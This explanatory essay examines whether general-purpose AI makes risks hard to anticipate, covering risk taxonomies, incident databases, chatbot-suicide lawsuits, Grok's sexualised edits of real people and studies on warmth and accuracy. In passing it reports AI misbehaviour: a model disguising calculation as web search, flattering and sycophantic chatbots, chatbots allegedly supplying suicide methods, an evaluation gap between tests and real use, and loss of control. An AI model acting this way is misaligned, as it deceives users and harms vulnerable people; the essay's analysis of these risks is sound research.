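# Whether general-purpose AI makes risks hard to anticipate, and what monitoring can do about it

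## What general-purpose AI is and how its risks are assessed

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do many kinds of task in many settings without anyone rebuilding it for each one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can each draft a letter, write software, explain a contract or, with the right tools attached, browse the web and operate a computer. Almost a billion people use such systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

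Engineers usually judge the safety of a product by asking what people will use it for and what could go wrong in that use. This method works poorly for general-purpose AI, which has no fixed list of uses. Many researchers have concluded that checks before release will miss some of its harms, and that developers and authorities must find these through monitoring. Monitoring means observing a system during training, testing or use to notice harm or signs of it.

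### Models and systems

Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI as models and systems "capable of performing a wide variety of tasks across different contexts". Narrow AI, by contrast, does one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. A model counts as general-purpose if it is adaptable, even if it doesn't handle language. The Report's examples include image generators, robot controllers and AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules. The Report includes AlphaFold 3 because researchers can use such predictors for several other problems, such as studying how proteins interact.

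The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, has its own definition. The first draft did not cover general-purpose models, and legislators added them as generative AI spread. Point 63 on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do "a wide range of distinct tasks". Other developers must also be able to build it into a variety of products. The definition applies regardless of how the company markets the model, but it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Neither definition specifies how many tasks a model must be able to do to count as general.

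A model is the trained program itself, and a system is the product that people use. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. The distinction matters for safety because a system can look narrow while the model inside it is general. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game whose makers had adapted OpenAI's language model GPT-3. With the right inputs, players could get the game to discuss any topic, which gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) conclude more generally that a model's properties carry over into every tool that contains it, however specialised the tool looks.

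### How safety work goes on a narrow product

One example is a program that examines chest scans and flags those that may show a tumour. The example and its numbers are invented, but the sequence of work is real.

The manufacturer first specifies the intended purpose. The AI Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Here, the use might be limited to scans of adults from named types of scanner, with a radiologist making the final decision.

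An assessor can list the hazards almost entirely from that statement. The program may miss a tumour or raise a false alarm. It may do worse on one make of scanner or one group of patients, and a tired radiologist may trust it too readily. A clinic may also use it on children, which the Act would class as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning a use outside the intended purpose that may result from ordinary human behaviour.

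The manufacturer can then test for each hazard. Suppose it takes 1,000 scans not used in training, 100 of which show a tumour. If the program flags 92 of those 100, it misses 8% of tumours. If it also flags 45 of the 900 healthy scans, its false-alarm rate is 5%. The manufacturer can work out both rates separately for each scanner, age group or sex. It can also alter parts of a scan to see which ones affect the result, which can reveal that the program has learned to recognise one hospital's label in the corner. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The test gives an estimate of the probability, and doctors already know a good deal about the severity.

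After release, the manufacturer watches for drift, a loss of accuracy that occurs when conditions change from those of the test. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner or begin to see a different mix of patients. Monitors know what to measure, because the same two rates, computed on new scans, show whether the program still works.

Relins and Birks, who study AI in policing, argue that building a narrow tool involves most of this safety work, because the developer has to define the task, collect examples with correct answers and measure the errors to make the tool work. Narrow tools can still be unsafe, and Relins and Birks do not claim otherwise. In criminal justice, for example, ProPublica journalists found that COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, was inaccurate and racially biased. They could find this out because COMPAS had a single task, so its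 scores could be compared with what defendants later did. As Ganguli and colleagues recount, the data included both for more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida.

General-purpose AI fails at the first step, defining a purpose, and the later steps depend on it. The AI Act defines a system's performance as its "ability [...] to achieve its intended purpose" and misuse as departure from that purpose, but its definition of a general-purpose model mentions no purpose. Most companies publish rules on what customers may do with their chatbots, but these rules do not define the limits of what the model will attempt. Without a purpose, the list of hazards has no natural end. Testing is also harder. An image classifier's answer can be checked against the right category, but Relins and Birks see no settled standard for most of the analysis and argument that people now request from a language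 model. Drift also has no meaning without an agreed level of performance to compare against.

Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it argues more from concepts than from measurements. The claim about testing is also too broad for some tasks, since a developer can check a sum or run a piece of code. The two authors reply with an experiment in which code that had passed its automatic checks was often still unfit for use. Developers also still use lists, but they start from abilities they fear, whereas the maker of the tumour classifier starts from a use. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated what the Report calls Frontier AI Safety Frameworks in 2025, which describe how they will handle serious risks from their most advanced models. Most focus on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks and on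 advanced autonomous behaviour.

Such a list is useful because it can be tested, but its coverage depends on what its writers thought of and prioritized. The frameworks give less attention to fake sexual images of real people, although 2.2% of respondents in a survey of more than 16,000 people in 10 countries reported that someone had made such images of them. That harm was well known, so its low place on the lists reflects the writers' priorities more than a failure to foresee it.

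### Where the concern comes from

In August 2021, a large group at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation models" for models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, 2021). They considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it because the phrase does not convey that such a model is unfinished and needs adapting before use.

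Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford saw two sources of trouble. One was emergence, meaning that the models' behaviour arises from training and nobody constructs it explicitly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with its predecessor's 1.5 billion. It could take on a new task from a description in plain words, which its makers had neither specifically trained it to do nor expected. The other source was homogenization, the reliance of many products on the same few models, so that every product inherits any defect in the model underneath. The tumour classifier is a specific system for specific users, and the Stanford group concluded that the social impact of such a system is easier to reason about than that of a model which others may adapt in unforeseen ways.

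Six months later, Ganguli and colleagues, all at the AI company Anthropic, made the point more precise by separating what developers can predict from what they cannot. Developers can predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data such as text. Loss falls along a power law as computing power, data and model size grow together. In its simplest form, the loss is roughly *a* × *C*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *C* is computing power and *a* and *b* are constants. This is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A company can therefore estimate a larger model's average performance before paying for it.

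Nobody can predict from the same line which tasks the model will manage, what people will feed into it or what it will answer. Ganguli and colleagues thought this combination was awkward for society, because predictable average performance attracts investment while uncertainty about these specifics makes the consequences of release hard to anticipate. They worked for a developer, which gave them inside knowledge but also a commercial interest in the claim that average performance is predictable.

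By 2026 the concern had spread from research papers to a government-backed assessment, in which Bengio and colleagues state that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Because abilities change quickly and evidence of their effects arrives slowly, policymakers may have to act before they know enough or leave society exposed while they wait.

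### The life of a model and who can watch it

Developers of current models begin with pre-training, in which they run billions or trillions of examples through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, alternating this refinement with tests until the model meets their specification.

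Pre-deployment evaluation is any test of a model's abilities or behaviour before it goes into use. Developers use standard question sets and "red teams", people who search for weaknesses as an attacker would. The results influence release decisions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. A model may still behave differently in real use than it did in the tests, a difference known as the evaluation gap.

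Many models then enter internal deployment, in which the company that made the model uses it for its own work, often before the public can. The company then releases the model through a website or app, through an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to it, or as "open weights", a copy of the model's parameters that anyone can download. Post-deployment monitoring is monitoring done once the model is in use.

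| Stage | What the developer can observe | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The data, the safety problems that come up, test results along the way | What the developer chooses to publish, which rarely includes details of the data |
| Pre-deployment evaluation | All the results of its own tests | A published summary (a "model card" or "system card"); outside testers see what their access allows |
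| Internal deployment | How its own staff use the model and how the model behaves | Almost nothing |
| Release | Requests that pass through its own services, but not the use of downloaded copies | The model's answers; with open weights, the model itself |
| Post-deployment monitoring | User feedback, performance figures, accounts it suspects of misuse | Incident databases, press investigations, companies' own reports |

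Internal deployment is the stage with the fewest observers, and it can involve the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have in-house systems that surpass anything available to the public. The European definition of a general-purpose AI model has a gap at nearly the same stage, because a model used only for its maker's research does not yet count as one. Outsiders can hardly make up for this by building a comparable model to study, because developing a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

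After a model is released, knowledge about it and its use is split between the developer and the firms that build on it. A firm that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model knows its customers but not how the developer trained the model. The developer may see the requests but know little about what happens to the answers. Developers also keep retraining parts of a model or connecting it to new sources of information, so a test result from before release may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

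### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to do harm, such as by cloning the voice of a victim's relative to commit fraud or by having the system write malicious code. Malfunctions are harms that arise because the system fails or behaves in ways its makers did not intend. They range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Malfunctions are a greater concern in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, because people have less chance to step in before the damage occurs.

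Systemic risks come from the spread of the technology through society and the economy. The Report discusses effects on the labour market and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves. No single answer from the system has to be wrong for such a harm to occur. Someone who read a million conversations between chatbots and office workers might find nothing amiss in any of them, while employment statistics showed fewer openings for beginners. (The AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the supply chain.)

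The families do not cover every risk, and they overlap. The 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of what AI can do, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition included. One fault can also belong to several families. Suppose a widely used model tends to leave the same security hole in the programs it writes, which is a malfunction. A criminal who finds the hole can use it to break into a company. This is misuse of a kind, though the criminal may never have touched the model. If thousands of firms in health care, finance and transport have relied on the same model, they all share the weakness.

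## What it means for a risk to be hard to anticipate

People who call a harm hard to anticipate may be making any of four claims:

- Nobody had thought of that kind of harm.
- People knew that such harm was possible, but not how often it would occur, when, or to whom.
- Someone foresaw the harm, and nobody acted on the warning.
- No feasible method would have revealed the harm in advance.

Only the last claim implies that the difficulty is inherent in the technology. If nobody had thought of a harm, a wider search might have found it. If people knew of the harm but not how often it would occur, they could have estimated that through a trial or early monitoring. If a company ignored a warning, better forecasting would not have helped.

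Whether a risk is hard to anticipate depends on how much effort to find it counts as feasible. A harm that a few specialists could have named in an afternoon is not inherently unforeseeable just because the developer never asked them. Many developers search very little for risks, so a developer's surprise is weak evidence that nobody could have foreseen a harm. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined the descriptions of 461,181 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the standard template unfilled. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are adaptations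 whose makers rely on the original model's documentation, so these numbers are a poor guide to the largest companies.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. His examples of risk include a champagne producer who loses some bottles to bursting. Because a nearly constant share bursts each year, the producer can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Nobody has comparable statistics for a business decision that is the first of its kind.

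Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, later separated how well people know the probabilities from how well they know the possible outcomes. To Knight's risk and uncertainty he added ignorance, where people know neither, and ambiguity, where they disagree about what the outcomes are or which of them matter. One of his examples of ignorance is chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. For decades, their makers did not estimate the chance of damage to the ozone layer because such damage was not among the outcomes they considered.

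The difference shows up in the usual sum for expected harm:

expected harm = *p*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>n</sub>*h*<sub>n</sub>

Here each *h* is the size of one possible harm and each *p* is its probability. Under risk, a planner can put a number on every *h* and *p*, and then buy insurance, compare costs with benefits or set a limit. Under American aviation rules, which Ziosi and colleagues cite, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

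Under uncertainty, the planner can list the harms but has no credible values for *p*, so the sum has no definite answer. The planner can still test each option against many imagined futures and choose one that does tolerably well in most of them. Planners for climate change and natural disasters use a formal version of this method called robust decision making. Ziosi and colleagues consider its suitability for the most advanced AI largely untested.

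Under ignorance, some possible outcomes are missing from the risk calculation, and nobody knows how many. Estimating the listed outcomes more carefully does not help with the missing ones. Stirling recommends measures that do not require a complete list, such as watching for a wide range of effects, keeping decisions reversible and not depending on a single technology.

These conditions describe what people know at a given time, so they can change if someone discovers the missing term. Ignorance of the term therefore does not show that a harm is inherently unforeseeable. That would be true only if no feasible inquiry could have found the term. The scheme does not cover neglected warnings, because the people concerned had the knowledge and did not use it.

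### How specific a forecast has to be

Whether anyone foresaw a harm also depends on how specifically the harm is described. "The model deceives its user" covers almost any case in which a model gives a false impression. That includes "calculator hacking", OpenAI's name for a model's habit of doing sums in its web-browsing tool while appearing to search, though nobody had described that particular behavior in advance. Two people can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether it was a surprise, because any harm counts as foreseen under a broad enough description and as unforeseen under a detailed enough one.

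A usable standard has to lie between these extremes. One candidate is to count a harm as anticipated if someone had described it specifically enough to design a test or safeguard for it. A harm that nobody had described this specifically is an unlisted risk.

Statements that Rao and colleagues collected from developers show how the criterion works. "Makes mistakes" fails because a tester would not know what to try. "Biases toward anime female characters" passes because a tester can generate a thousand characters and count how many fit that description. "Outputs realistic faces", which a developer wrote about a video generator, is less clear. A tester can easily check whether the faces look real, but the harm comes from how someone uses them. They might appear in a scam, a political forgery or a false dating profile, and each use calls for a different safeguard. Rao and colleagues conclude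 that a risk description should at least specify the situation in which the harm might occur.

The criterion is too easy to meet if any conceivable test is enough, because a determined engineer can write some test for "deception". Under a stricter version, a description would count only if a test written from it alone, by someone unaware of the later event, would have caught that event. Nobody can run this experiment cleanly after the event, because everyone knows what happened. Another weakness is that a warning in an academic journal counts even if no engineer at the company saw it, so the criterion measures what was foreseeable better than what a given developer foresaw.

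### Emotional reliance on chatbots

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It did this largely by turning the user's statements into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He was disturbed by how quickly people became emotionally involved with such a simple program.

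Fifty-five years after ELIZA, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, described the harm in more practical terms in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). They listed 21 risks and marked each as "observed" or "anticipated". One anticipated risk was that people would treat chatbots as human. To illustrate it, they invented an exchange in which an anxious user asks for therapy or a friend and the chatbot claims to be a fully qualified therapist. They also noted that a model that truthfully answers a question about methods of suicide misses the chance to recommend a helpline, and they cited a trial in which a medical chatbot built on GPT-3 advised a fictitious patient to commit suicide.

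A tester could have used these passages to design a test that presents a model with a distressed user and records whether the model claims qualifications it lacks, encourages self-harm or fails to point the user to help. By that criterion, people had anticipated this kind of harm before ChatGPT existed.

The lawsuits that followed concern harm that allegedly developed more slowly. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son. They allege that over months of conversation ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which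 Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, which left undecided whether the chatbots had caused the harm.

The invented exchange of 2021 consists of one question and one answer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. A model might therefore have passed a test based on the 2021 description and still failed a user who talked to it every night for half a year. Weidinger and colleagues warned, by analogy with video recommendations, that chatbots might encourage excessive use, but they did not describe safeguards weakening as a conversation grows longer. Flattery can add to the problem. OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and named emotional over-reliance among its concerns about the update.

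The scale was also unknown. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so that is roughly 1.2 million people a week. The estimate does not measure how many of them ChatGPT helped or harmed, and many would have been in distress without it. But a company can get such a figure only once people are using the product. In this case people knew the kind of harm long in advance, but the published warnings did not cover one important way safeguards fail, and the rate was uncertain in Knight's sense.

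### Sexualised images of real people

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, can edit pictures and reply publicly on the social network X. From late December 2025, X users replied to photographs of women, and sometimes children, by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok often produced the images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate did not separate edited photographs of real people from pictures generated from text alone. X restricted image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers on 9 January, and on 14 January it announced a block on edits that undressed real people or put them in bikinis.

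This harm is missing from the 21 risks of 2021 because Weidinger and colleagues left out models that combine language with images, but it was already well known elsewhere. Pornographic deepfakes, which put a real person's face into a fabricated video, spread on Reddit in late 2017. In 2019 a developer released DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, and withdrew it within days after a public outcry. The same year, the security firm Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfake videos it had found online were pornography made without consent.

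This harm meets the criterion more easily than most. A tester can upload a photograph of a consenting adult, ask the system to undress the person and see what comes back. Refusing such requests is an obvious safeguard. xAI also had a recent warning about its own product. In August 2025, a journalist at The Verge reported that Grok's video tool had produced topless clips of the singer Taylor Swift, although the journalist had not asked for nudity. The harm was foreseen, but the company did not act on it adequately.

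The speed and volume were harder to predict. Users had to seek out earlier "nudifying" apps, whereas Grok worked inside a social network, where one user's request showed thousands of others what was possible. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies' safety frameworks start from a model's abilities and address how people get access to it less systematically. Testing the image model alone could have shown that it would undress people in images, but not how many users would ask it to. Bengio and colleagues write that the making of intimate images without consent is well documented, but that there is still little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

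### A 2021 list against later harms

Two cases chosen for their prominence cannot show how often people foresee harms, so a broader check is to compare an early list of risks with what happened later. The list by Weidinger and colleagues suits this purpose because they finished it in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and recorded which risks had not yet materialised. Of the 21 risks, they marked 11 as observed and 10 as anticipated.

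At least five of the ten anticipated risks have since been reported as actual events. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) identifies cases of fraud by impersonation, political disinformation and disputes over the replacement of human artists. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyberattacks. The chatbot lawsuits concern the fifth risk, unsafe reliance on a system that seems human.

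The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported failures and harms that volunteers edit. Rao and colleagues sorted the 869 incidents it held in January 2025 into seven categories. For a rough comparison, the right-hand column shows the nearest entries among the 21 risks for each category.

| Category of harm | Share of 869 incidents | Nearest entries in the 2021 list |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 27% | Four risks, all observed by 2021 |
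| System failures and limitations | 24% | No heading of its own |
| Malicious use | 22% | Four risks, all anticipated |
| Misinformation | 13% | Three risks, all observed |
| Privacy and security | 8% | Three risks, one observed and two anticipated |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4% | Four risks, two observed and two anticipated |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 2% | Three risks, one observed and two anticipated |

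The list appears to cover about three quarters of the incidents. The 24% in the missing category overstates the gap, because the database covers all kinds of AI and the list comes from a paper on language models. One incident in that category, for example, involved a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers.

The agreement is partly circular, however. The seven categories come from a collection of published risks compiled at MIT, and *The AI risk repository* (2024) explains that its compilers used a 2022 version of Weidinger's list as their starting framework. Incidents sorted into these categories will therefore tend to match Weidinger's list. Rao and colleagues also used a language model for the sorting, and such a model will usually assign some category to any input. When they sorted developers' statements under Weidinger's older headings, which had no place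 for plain technical failure, more than 62% ended up under "representation and toxicity".

Li and colleagues did a finer check by hand on 499 incidents from two databases, all involving generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video. They began with harms from earlier lists and added new ones where an incident did not fit. They ended with 41 harms, only one of which, "overburdening ecosystems", they had not found in earlier literature. In one example of this harm, several magazines received so many poor machine-written stories that their editors closed online submissions.

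Li and colleagues also recorded what had gone wrong in each of the 499 incidents. They attributed only 6 to a plausible use that the developer had failed to anticipate, and 198 to malicious use. Both the count of 6 and the single new harm probably understate how much went unanticipated. They worked from public reports, which rarely reveal what a developer had considered. Their starting lists were also more recent than the 2021 paper, and one had already been tested on reported incidents.

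Whether even the one new harm counts as unlisted depends on how specific a description has to be. Weidinger and colleagues mention that automated submissions overwhelmed a 2017 American public consultation on internet regulation. They were concerned that the submissions created a false impression of majority opinion, and they did not discuss the burden of reading them. A magazine editor could hardly have designed a safeguard from that passage, so by the criterion the harm was unlisted in 2021.

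An ordinary method could still have identified the risk of a magazine being flooded with stories. In a hazard and operability study, which chemical engineers have long used, a team applies words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process and asks what would follow. Applying "more" to the stories arriving at a magazine would reveal the risk of a flood, but the team would first have to know to study magazines. It could never finish checking every institution that accepts text from the public. Ziosi and colleagues observe that such methods suit systems with clear boundaries and are harder to apply to general-purpose AI. The case therefore gives some support to the claim that open-ended use makes complete lists of risks impossible, but little to the claim that nobody could have foreseen this particular harm.

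The larger gap in the 2021 list is that Weidinger and colleagues wrote about text, while 280 of the 499 incidents involved systems that produced images, video, sound or a mixture. Their example of fraud is an email from a supposed relative who wants bank details. Li and colleagues found companies that had lost money to deepfake impersonations of their executives. The broad forecast that criminals would use AI to pose as people their victims trust was correct, but a filter for suspicious emails does not stop a faked video call. Weidinger and colleagues stated that they were limiting the list to text and excluding risks from abilities several years away, and that it would need updating. Readers can easily forget such limits, and Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning that catalogues of risk may convey a misleading sense of completeness.

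Listing a risk also does not guarantee that it gets attention. Malicious use accounted for 22% of incidents but only 4% of the risks that developers mentioned. It made up 17% of the risks in the MIT collection, which come from researchers.

### What incident databases leave out

All of these comparisons depend on what people report. By March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports, according to a count cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Most of the reports give only basic details and don't label the type of harm. Definitions also differ on whether to include harm that could have happened but did not, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out. Li and colleagues had to settle unclear cases by imagining the worst plausible outcome. For example, when a chatbot had persuaded someone to have a dog put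 down, they assumed the decision was wrong.

Press coverage distorts the proportions because a deepfake of a politician is more newsworthy than a badly cleaned set of training data. Li and colleagues suspect that journalists over-report such impersonations and that companies keep quiet about faults they find in development. Workers and students who use AI against the rules also have reason to hide it. The 198 cases of malicious use therefore do not establish that 40% of all harm from generative AI is deliberate.

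Slow harms are largely absent from the two databases that Li and colleagues used, because both define an incident as a single event. A gradual loss of skill, or of work for illustrators, does not qualify. Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18% of the risks that researchers list but 4% of recorded incidents. Rao and colleagues regard the researchers as forward-looking. That may be right, but incident counts cannot confirm this, because the same gap would appear if the researchers were exaggerating.

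The most serious bias is against the harms that this comparison is meant to find. People report an AI incident when they recognise both the harm and AI's part in it, which is easier if they have heard of something similar. A harm of an unlisted kind may therefore be recorded under another name or not at all. For example, a database of refrigerant incidents in 1960 would have included leaks and fires but not damage to the ozone layer, which had not yet been linked to refrigerants.

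## The argument from open-ended use

Incident records are weakest for unfamiliar harms, so they cannot settle how many of those harms exist. People who expect AI to cause harms that nobody catches before release rely instead on an argument about the technology itself. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, use it to call for monitoring of AI after release. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), use it to propose a public system for reporting harm from AI, like those that already exist for medicines and aircraft. In full, the argument runs as follows:

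1. Nobody can list in advance everything that people will use a general-purpose model for.
2. Training gives the model abilities and tendencies that nobody specified.
3. Whether the model causes harm depends on the setting as well as on the model.
4. Tests before release cover only a sample of the situations that will arise.
5. Therefore some harms will first appear in use.

The premises do not guarantee that harm will occur in untested situations, since all of those situations might turn out to be harmless. That is very unlikely with hundreds of millions of users, because even a tiny share of harmful situations would produce some harm. The conclusion leaves open which harms will appear, how many and how serious, and it does not imply that any of them was inherently unforeseeable.

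The claims about uses and settings reinforce each other. An assessor who lists 50 uses and 40 settings has 2,000 combinations to consider, and each further use adds another 40. The claims about unplanned abilities and the limits of testing need separate evidence.

### Whether anyone can list the uses

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, used an automated classifier to sort about 1.1 million conversations by topic. Nearly 80% fell under practical guidance, information seeking or writing. Programming made up 4.2% of messages, relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, and games and role play 0.4%.

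The three headings that cover most uses are too broad to show which uses are hazardous, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem against the claim that nobody can list the uses. Practical guidance, for example, includes both advice on roasting a chicken and advice on chest pain. Even a small share of use can also be a large number of messages. People were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, and 0.4% of that is 72 million.

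Anthropic's researchers produced a finer breakdown in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), using a language model to group a million conversations with Claude by subject. The largest group, web and mobile app development, made up only about a tenth of them. Smaller groups included dream interpretation, football analysis, disaster preparation and crossword hints. To protect privacy, the method drops groups with too few users, so the results omit the rarest uses.

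Use also spreads beyond the expected field when an institution provides a model to its staff. *Real-World Usage Patterns of Large Language Models in Healthcare* describes an academic medical centre that gave its staff secure access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between December 2023 and May 2024. Of 25,173 interactions from 3,913 users, only 64.1% related to healthcare. A safety review that considered only healthcare questions would have missed about 9,000 interactions.

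In all three cases, researchers listed the uses after people had started using the system. Before release, a developer can list broad categories and many examples, but not every use in enough detail to design a test or safeguard for each.

Relins and Birks explain why organisations that adopt these models seldom have such a list either. Narrow tools were slow and expensive to build, so there were few enough for regulators and auditors to keep up with. With a general-purpose model, a new application requires only a prompt. An officer who drafts emails with a chatbot can also ask it to summarise a witness statement or sort referrals about vulnerable children by urgency. Nobody has to define either task first, and staff in public services often adopt these tools without waiting for a formal decision.

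Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can reliably identify the risky uses, which would make it hard for managers to review only those. A summary of an incident report looks like a clerical convenience, but it carries more risk when a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. The risk depends on where the summary goes within the organisation, which the officer who asked for it may not know.

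The argument from open-ended use establishes that nobody is forced to list an AI model's uses, but not that listing them is impossible. A police force could require officers to register each new use and forbid unregistered ones. Relins and Birks want a stricter policy that pauses operational use in policing until researchers have developed methods and evidence for specific police tasks, a standard they consider achievable. But they also hold that each deployment has to generate its own evidence under operational conditions, which is hard to do during a pause. A trial could avoid this problem if officers wrote their own summaries as usual, acted only on those, and compared them with the model's afterwards.

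### How far harm depends on the setting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known version of the claim about settings in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. The wording may be the same as in honest marketing. The harm comes from the link or attachment, which the criminal adds later and the model has no access to. A developer who trains the model to refuse such requests will either obstruct honest marketers or let criminals through. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences work better where the context is visible, such as in filters that scan incoming email.

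Bengio and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that good benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. One of them, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), examines what happens when a developer makes a chatbot friendlier. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and rewrote every answer to be warmer while keeping its content. They then trained five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

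Ibrahim and colleagues asked the original and the warm models the same questions, all with checkable answers. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, and the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. But the warm models did about as well as the originals on two popular benchmarks for general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

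To check that warmth was responsible, rather than retraining itself, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same conversations. Error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. Instructing a model to be warm also made it less reliable, though less consistently than training it to be warm did.

The size of the effect depended on what the user wrote. The gap in error rate between the warm and original models was 6.8 points when the questions included no personal remark, and 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. When the user added a wrong belief ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London"), the gap was 11 points.

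The same change to a model can therefore do more damage in one product than in another. Suppose, purely for illustration, that sad users write 5% of the messages to an office assistant and 60% of those to a companionship app. Applying the measured gaps gives the following increases in the error rate:

office assistant: 0.95 × 6.8 + 0.05 × 11.9 ≈ 7.1 points

companionship app: 0.40 × 6.8 + 0.60 × 11.9 ≈ 9.9 points

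Ibrahim and colleagues found every one of these errors in offline tests, so their study does not support Bengio and colleagues' inference that some harms surface only during deployment. They showed that popular benchmarks miss errors which a purpose-built test can find. Bengio and colleagues also quote an increase of 10 to 30 points. That range appears in the preprint's summary and in the journal version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, but it is well above the preprint's average of 7.43.

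Bengio and colleagues' description of the other study needs a larger correction. They say that models that scored well on benchmarks gave unsafe or ambiguous medical answers "across more than 300,000 real interactions". The interactions were test calls. Hippocratic AI, a company whose AI agents telephone patients, hired 6,234 American nurses and doctors to try out its product in 307,038 calls, which it counts separately from 1.85 million calls with patients.

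The agent explains things to patients, follows up on their care and handles administration, but it does not diagnose. In *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, nurses reviewed each call flagged for a possible error, and doctors ruled on the harder cases. The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in an early prototype to 96.79%, 98.75% and 99.38% in the next three versions. Advice that might have caused minor harm fell from 1.32% to 0.07%. Concerns about severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10% before falling to 0.00%.

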